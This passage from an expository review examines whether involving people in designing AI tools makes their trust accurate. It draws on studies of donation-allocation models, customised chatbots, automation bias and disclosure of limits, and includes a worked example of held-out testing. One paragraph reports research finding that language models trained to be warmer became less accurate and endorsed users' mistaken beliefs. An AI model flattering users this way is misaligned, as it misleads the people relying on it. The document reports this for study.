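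Each participant first chose which of two organisations should receive a donation, 40 to 50 times, given facts such as travel time and local poverty. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on these choices. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 answered further questions to retrain the machine-learning model. To compare that model with the scoring rules, the researchers had participants make 50 new choices and counted how many each predicted correctly.

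For the 14 people with complete results, the machine-learning models predicted an average of 83% of choices and the scoring rules 78%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some models were poor, however. One that was trained on a volunteer's choices predicted only 56% of the new ones, while that volunteer's scoring rules predicted 80%.

The researchers showed participants these results and went through every case in which a model had disagreed with the participants or with the other model. Participants then chose the model that better represented their beliefs, without knowing which was which. Unlike Fell's participants, who had mostly seen errors they could correct immediately, they saw errors on new cases that stayed uncorrected, so they could base their opinions of the models on how the models had actually performed.

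One participant from a recipient organisation chose the scoring rules he had written, which had predicted 76% of his choices, over a machine-learning model that had predicted 90%. He did not trust his own answers to the individual questions and thought that policy should follow principles, so attachment to his own rules may not explain his decision. If he was right, the machine-learning model had accurately learned choices that he did not endorse. Another participant had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, then decided while writing her rules that size should not matter. For both, a model's accuracy depended on which version of their preferences the researchers treated as correct.

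Despite this careful test, Lee and colleagues did not measure whether participants' trust was accurate. They did not ask people to guess a model's score before seeing it, or to predict how the model would do on further cases. In interviews, participants reported more trust in the algorithm and in the organisation. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could handle such complex decisions came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models performed and how much work had gone into them. Only the performance was evidence that the models worked. A donor thought the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

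Participation did not raise every kind of trust. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after discovering that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still trusted the algorithm but was glad that a person would make the final decision. She had learned something about how other people's priorities would affect the recommendations.

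A donor's own model was also only a small part of the final algorithm. For each donation, all the individual models ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined their rankings as votes. Staff had 46% of the votes, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A donor whose own model predicted 90% of her choices therefore could not infer that the final algorithm would agree with her 90% of the time, so her model's accuracy was not a sound reason to trust the algorithm.

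The researchers tested the combined algorithm separately on records of 1,760 past donations. In this simulation, it distributed food more evenly than the staff had. On a scale where 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means one receives them all, the algorithm's allocations scored 42 and the staff's 68. The typical journey was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15. Greater trust may have been justified, but participants had not estimated any of these results, so it is unclear whether they expected too much or too little.

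*The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people are more inclined to trust AI tools when they understand how and why the tools use certain data. The interviews support that claim about how much people trust the tools, but they do not show that participants were better than other people at judging when the algorithm's recommendations were good.

### People who customise their own chatbots

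Most people who shape an AI system today do so without a designer, by writing lasting instructions for a chatbot. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues questioned 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customised services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai (*I wanted it to feel more personal*, 2026). About a quarter had wanted to make the AI more trustworthy or reliable, for example by telling it to check its answers against credible sources or to admit when it did not know something.

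Many participants were pleased with the results, and 79% described better support, mainly with practical tasks. Some felt more confident in the answers because they had set the AI's tone, values, sources or limits. One participant reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent", but the researchers had no independent figure to compare with this estimate and did not test any of the customised systems. They mention inflated trust only as a possibility.

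A customised chatbot may deserve more trust than the original. An instruction to explain the user's circumstances in every answer could make the advice more relevant, and an instruction to admit uncertainty could prevent some false statements. But either instruction could merely change how the answers sound. If citations make a user think the chatbot is more accurate, researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire about her experience whether it is.

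Some customisation could reduce accuracy. Forty per cent of participants wanted emotional support or companionship, and many of them asked for a warm and reassuring tone. Skjuve and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Written instructions may have a weaker effect than training, so this finding is a reason to test customised chatbots, not evidence that the participants' chatbots were worse. Other participants asked for the opposite, and 19% wanted an AI that would challenge them.

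A sense of ownership may also change how people react to errors. Skjuve and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Song and others in which people who customised an AI felt more strongly that it was theirs and were more forgiving when it failed. Forgiving an occasional error is reasonable if the AI is usually right, but a user who excuses every error will be slow to notice when the AI is unreliable.

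Customising a chatbot can also teach people that their influence over it is limited. About 70% of participants changed their instructions after the initial set-up, often because they were unhappy with the results. One had told the AI to stop agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Another thought it was still the same system underneath the customisation. However, the study did not ask participants how often they expected the AI to be right.

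## How participatory projects can support accurate trust

Fell's participants never saw how their agents answered new questions, so nothing in the project gave them a reason to lower their opinion of the agents. A project can avoid this by testing the tool in front of the people who helped make it. Researchers have tried several ways of correcting people's trust, but mostly with people who had no part in making the tool, so there is little direct evidence of how well these methods work on people with a stake in the result.

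### Showing participants where the tool fails

Seeing a tool fail seems to teach people more than being warned that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) supports this with an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half of them saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults.

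In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then overlooked the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% also missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid overlook faults in training. The next time the aid overlooked a fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second group learned in training. The groups were very small, so the percentages are imprecise.

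The lesson also did not carry over to another kind of failure. Students who had seen the aid overlook faults did not check its diagnoses any more carefully, and 74% of all the students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more alert to missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that users need to see failures of each of a tool's main functions. At the clinic, receptionists who know about the appointment tool's false alarms would also need to see patients it failed to flag.

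Even this may not be enough, since a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to reject it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated aid even when it is wrong. The spacecraft experiment suggests that training can at least reduce some of the resulting errors.

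In a more recent experiment, reported in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about a language model by describing in words what it did well and badly. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old by then. Before and after the lesson, participants looked at the same 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

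Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied some descriptions to questions they did not fit. The study had no untaught comparison group, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

Knowing when an AI will fail does not always lead to better answers. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports an earlier attempt to teach people this. According to Stringham and colleagues, the teaching helped people who worked with an image-recognition model but not those who worked with a language model. They note that people may correctly expect the AI to get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it themselves.

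### Predicting the result of a held-out test

To measure how often the tool fails, the clinic needs to test it on a random sample of ordinary appointments that were not used to develop it. Failures that designers pick for teaching cannot show this rate. If participants study the test results and suggest changes that fix the errors, the next test needs a new sample, because the old one has now been used to develop the tool. This is a standard way to measure accuracy. It may also correct the trust of people who helped to build the tool, but this is an inference.

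Before the test, each participant can privately write down how many cases she expects the tool to get right. This makes her calibration gap measurable and makes it harder for her to believe afterwards that she had expected the result. She can also mark the cases she expects the tool to get wrong, which shows whether she knows where it fails.

People can learn a good deal by making predictions and then finding out whether they were right. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched brief animations of coloured dots. They saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and predicted whether the answer was right. After each of 50 predictions, they found out whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

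In one experiment, participants judged an overconfident AI correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Calibration improved in all four versions of the experiment, even one in which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, although 44% of participants in that version never learned the pattern well. Every group made predictions and received feedback, so the experiment does not show whether making predictions improved calibration beyond the effect of feedback.

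Asking people for their opinion without giving them feedback seems to do little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported their trust in an AI made correct final decisions 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for users who did not. The over-reliance rates were 34.8% and 37.2%, respectively. Participants should therefore see the test result soon after they predict it. Someone who has spent months on the tool might still explain away a bad score. Agreeing beforehand on what would count as a bad score could make this harder, but that is also untested.

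### What a test on 20 cases can show

Suppose the clinic staff who helped design the appointment tool predict that it will be right in 90% of cases. It gets 14 of 20 held-out test cases right, or 70%. The calibration gap is 90 − 70 = +20 percentage points, so the staff appear to overtrust the tool.

The 70% is an estimate, because another 20 cases would probably give a different score. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 50% to 90%. This formula is unreliable with so few cases. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 48% to 85%.

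The staff almost certainly expected too much of the tool, since a tool that is right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer cases right in only about 1% of such tests. Their estimate could have been too high by anywhere from about 5 to 42 percentage points, based on the Wilson method.

If the staff had predicted 80%, the measured gap would be +10 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from −5 to +32, so they might have been exactly right or even too pessimistic. A tool that is right 80% of the time gets 14 or fewer out of 20 in about one test in five.

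Testing more cases would narrow the range. The table shows what the staff could conclude from tests of different sizes if the tool were right in 70% of the cases in each.

| Held-out cases | Right | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap if staff predicted 90% | Gap if staff predicted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | +5 to +42 | −5 to +32 |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% | +11 to +31 | +1 to +21 |
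| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% | +15 to +25 | +5 to +15 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. Asking more staff for predictions would improve the estimate of what they expect but add no information about the tool. A clinic that sees 60 patients a day could collect 320 outcomes in six working days, but a hospital with a tool for a rare disease might need years.

A small test is even less informative about where a tool fails. If only 4 of the 20 patients are new to the clinic, the tool could predict new patients' attendance very poorly and still get most of those four right by luck. Twenty cases are enough to expose extreme overconfidence, but passing such a test does not show that staff's trust is well calibrated.

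### Outside judges and later versions

People who did not build the tool should decide which of its outputs are right. This matters little when a tool predicts missed appointments, which anyone can count, but more when it summarises patients' records, because a designer may be inclined to excuse an omission. Builders can also choose test cases or measures of success that favour their tool. Some reviews of tools that assess the risk of reoffending have found that the tools' designers report better results than independent researchers do, although other reviews have not. These are reasons to think participants will receive more accurate evidence if outsiders judge the tool, but they do not show that participants' trust will improve.

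A test result also applies only to the version tested. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Co-design and Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Health*, point out that developers can change or repurpose an AI tool after its release without further input from the people who helped design it. Staff whose trust was well calibrated before an update may therefore trust the new version too much or too little.

People's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses can also go out of date. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-4o, a later model, was wrong that often on only one skill. Someone who had learned the older model's five weaknesses would be too wary of the tool on at least four of those skills if her software switched to GPT-4o.

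It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with new cases after each major update and ask participants for new predictions. Researchers have yet to show how much this improves calibration. Fell's stricter proposal, also untested, is to let an agent act only on matters where tests have shown that it represents its owner well.

### Telling users about a model's limits

Involving users takes much more time than giving them a page about what the tool does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information affects trust. Its 418 participants, chosen to represent the British public, judged an AI that looks for melanoma, a form of skin cancer, in photographs. The AI gave each photograph a melanoma score and a reliability score, and highlighted the areas that had influenced it most.

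The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each one was. The top 10% could earn a bonus for accurate estimates, so participants had no reason to overstate or understate their trust.

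People who were told about the AI's limits with distorted photographs trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples. Their average trust was 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67. They also gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging 75% compared with 69%. They may have taken openness about limits as a sign of quality. But another group saw the same kinds of examples without the warning and did not differ significantly from the warned group, so the extra trust may have come from the examples or from having more information in general.

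It is less clear whether the information made trust more accurate. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' judgements with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about distorted photographs and the group that saw no examples differed significantly in calibration on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Seeing only confident examples rather than only unconfident ones made no difference.

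Each participant also saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well participants' trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained only about 3% more. The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone estimates that the AI is right 70% of the time, whichever set of predictions they see. People whose set contains 70% correct predictions have a gap of zero, and people whose set contains 50% have a gap of +20. The set would explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from it. The set explained about 6% of the variation in participants' raw trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 5%.

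Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. One likely reason is that the researchers did not tell them which predictions were right, and most people cannot tell from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. Li and Steyvers's participants found out after every prediction whether it was right, and their calibration improved. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that people learn how far to trust an AI mainly when they find out whether its predictions were right.

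Users who help develop a tool may find it easier to judge how far to trust it, because testing often shows them whether its outputs were right. But an organisation could show the same outcomes to users who had no part in the project. To compare the approaches, researchers could randomly assign staff to three groups. The first would read about the tool's limits, the second would predict its test results and then see them, and the third would help design the tool before doing the same prediction exercise. If the last two groups were equally well calibrated, helping with the design would have added nothing to the benefit of the exercise.

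### Participation without influence

Some critics object that organisations invite participation to make a decision look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which a project appears participatory but takes more from participants than it gives them. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people produce or label data, often without pay or even without knowing it. Participation as consultation is short-term involvement, such as a workshop, and participation as justice is a lasting partnership that benefits everyone.

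Sloane and colleagues note that designers have used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, and that international development agencies have used them to overcome local opposition. They also describe planning workshops that cities require before approving a project, in which experts may ignore what participants say. If a clinic holds workshops because it expects staff to resist a tool, it can reduce their resistance without giving them any evidence that the tool works.

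Donia and Shaw argue that co-design lends legitimacy to AI tools in health care, and that developers may use patients' involvement to advance goals that more powerful people have already set. Even designers who want to share control with patients may have little control themselves. Donia and Shaw cite a study of a physical rehabilitation algorithm whose assessments of patients' movements depended on the software's capabilities as well as the physiotherapists' judgement. A patient who trusts such a tool because the designers listened to her may overestimate how much the designers could change.

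Participants can also have real influence without gaining much from it. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office technology and save time and money. Consumers got better products, but the people who helped design them did not necessarily benefit.

These critical essays and reviews do not measure how often participation is a pretence or how it affects calibration, but they describe how a project could produce overtrust without anyone lying about the tool. Telling participants at the start which decisions are still open, and later what changed because of their advice, would help them judge how much influence they had. The workplace studies suggest that the degree of influence affects how people work with a system. Sloane and colleagues also recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt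 out, paying them for their work, and building a public database of failed participatory projects.

### Other reasons to involve people

Participation can be worthwhile even if it does not improve calibration. Donia and Shaw recount that the Scandinavian projects that began the participatory tradition in the 1970s taught workers and union officials about computer systems so that they could bargain with employers over their use. Two beliefs from that tradition remain influential. One is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and the other is that designers need people's practical knowledge, which may be hard to put into words. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) likewise lists sharing power, learning from participants and fair procedure among the reasons for participation.

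The argument from rights does not depend on how accurate anyone's predictions are. A patient may want a say in whether the clinic predicts her attendance at all, or in what it may do with the prediction. Her claim to be heard would be just as strong even if taking part left her with a mistaken view of the tool's accuracy.

Fairness is a separate concern because people can have perfectly calibrated trust in an unfair tool. Suppose the appointment tool is right for 90% of patients with a mobile phone and 60% of those without one, and the staff know both figures. Their calibration gap is zero for each group, yet patients without a phone get worse predictions. Including some of these patients in the project might persuade the clinic to fix the problem. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues make a similar case in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* for involving racially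 minoritised communities, which badly designed health AI could harm but which have had little say in its development.

But involving people doesn't guarantee a fair or better tool. Donia and Shaw argue that including a marginalised group does not remove the causes of its marginalisation, and that an ethical process can have unethical consequences. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) relays a related warning against treating mere inclusion as participation. A project that claims to make a tool fairer or to calibrate trust therefore needs to measure whether it did.

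### When raising trust conflicts with making it accurate

If people undertrust a tool at the start, a project can make their trust more accurate by raising it, but only until their estimate of the tool's performance matches its actual performance. If they already overtrust the tool, raising their trust makes it less accurate.

People may not judge an AI most accurately under the conditions they prefer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which the conditions people liked and trusted least were also those in which they performed best on cases the AI got wrong. The paper recommends making users check the AI's advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. Such questions slow people down and may annoy them, so a project that measured only satisfaction might remove the questions.

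The conflict also affects what project leaders want participants to see. A leader whose success depends on how many staff adopt the tool has a reason to show participants its best cases and postpone a difficult test. An organisation could reduce this pressure by putting someone else in charge of the test and deciding in advance what score would delay the launch. These suggestions are inferred from the leader's incentives, and their effect on participants' trust has not been tested.

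After a result of 14 out of 20, the clinic could tell staff to expect less of the tool, or improve it until it performs as well as they expect. If the clinic improves the tool, it would need to confirm the improvement on new appointments before telling staff that their original estimate is now right. If the tool cannot be improved, some staff may trust it less than when they joined the project. That might look like a failure in a satisfaction survey, even if their estimates had become more accurate.
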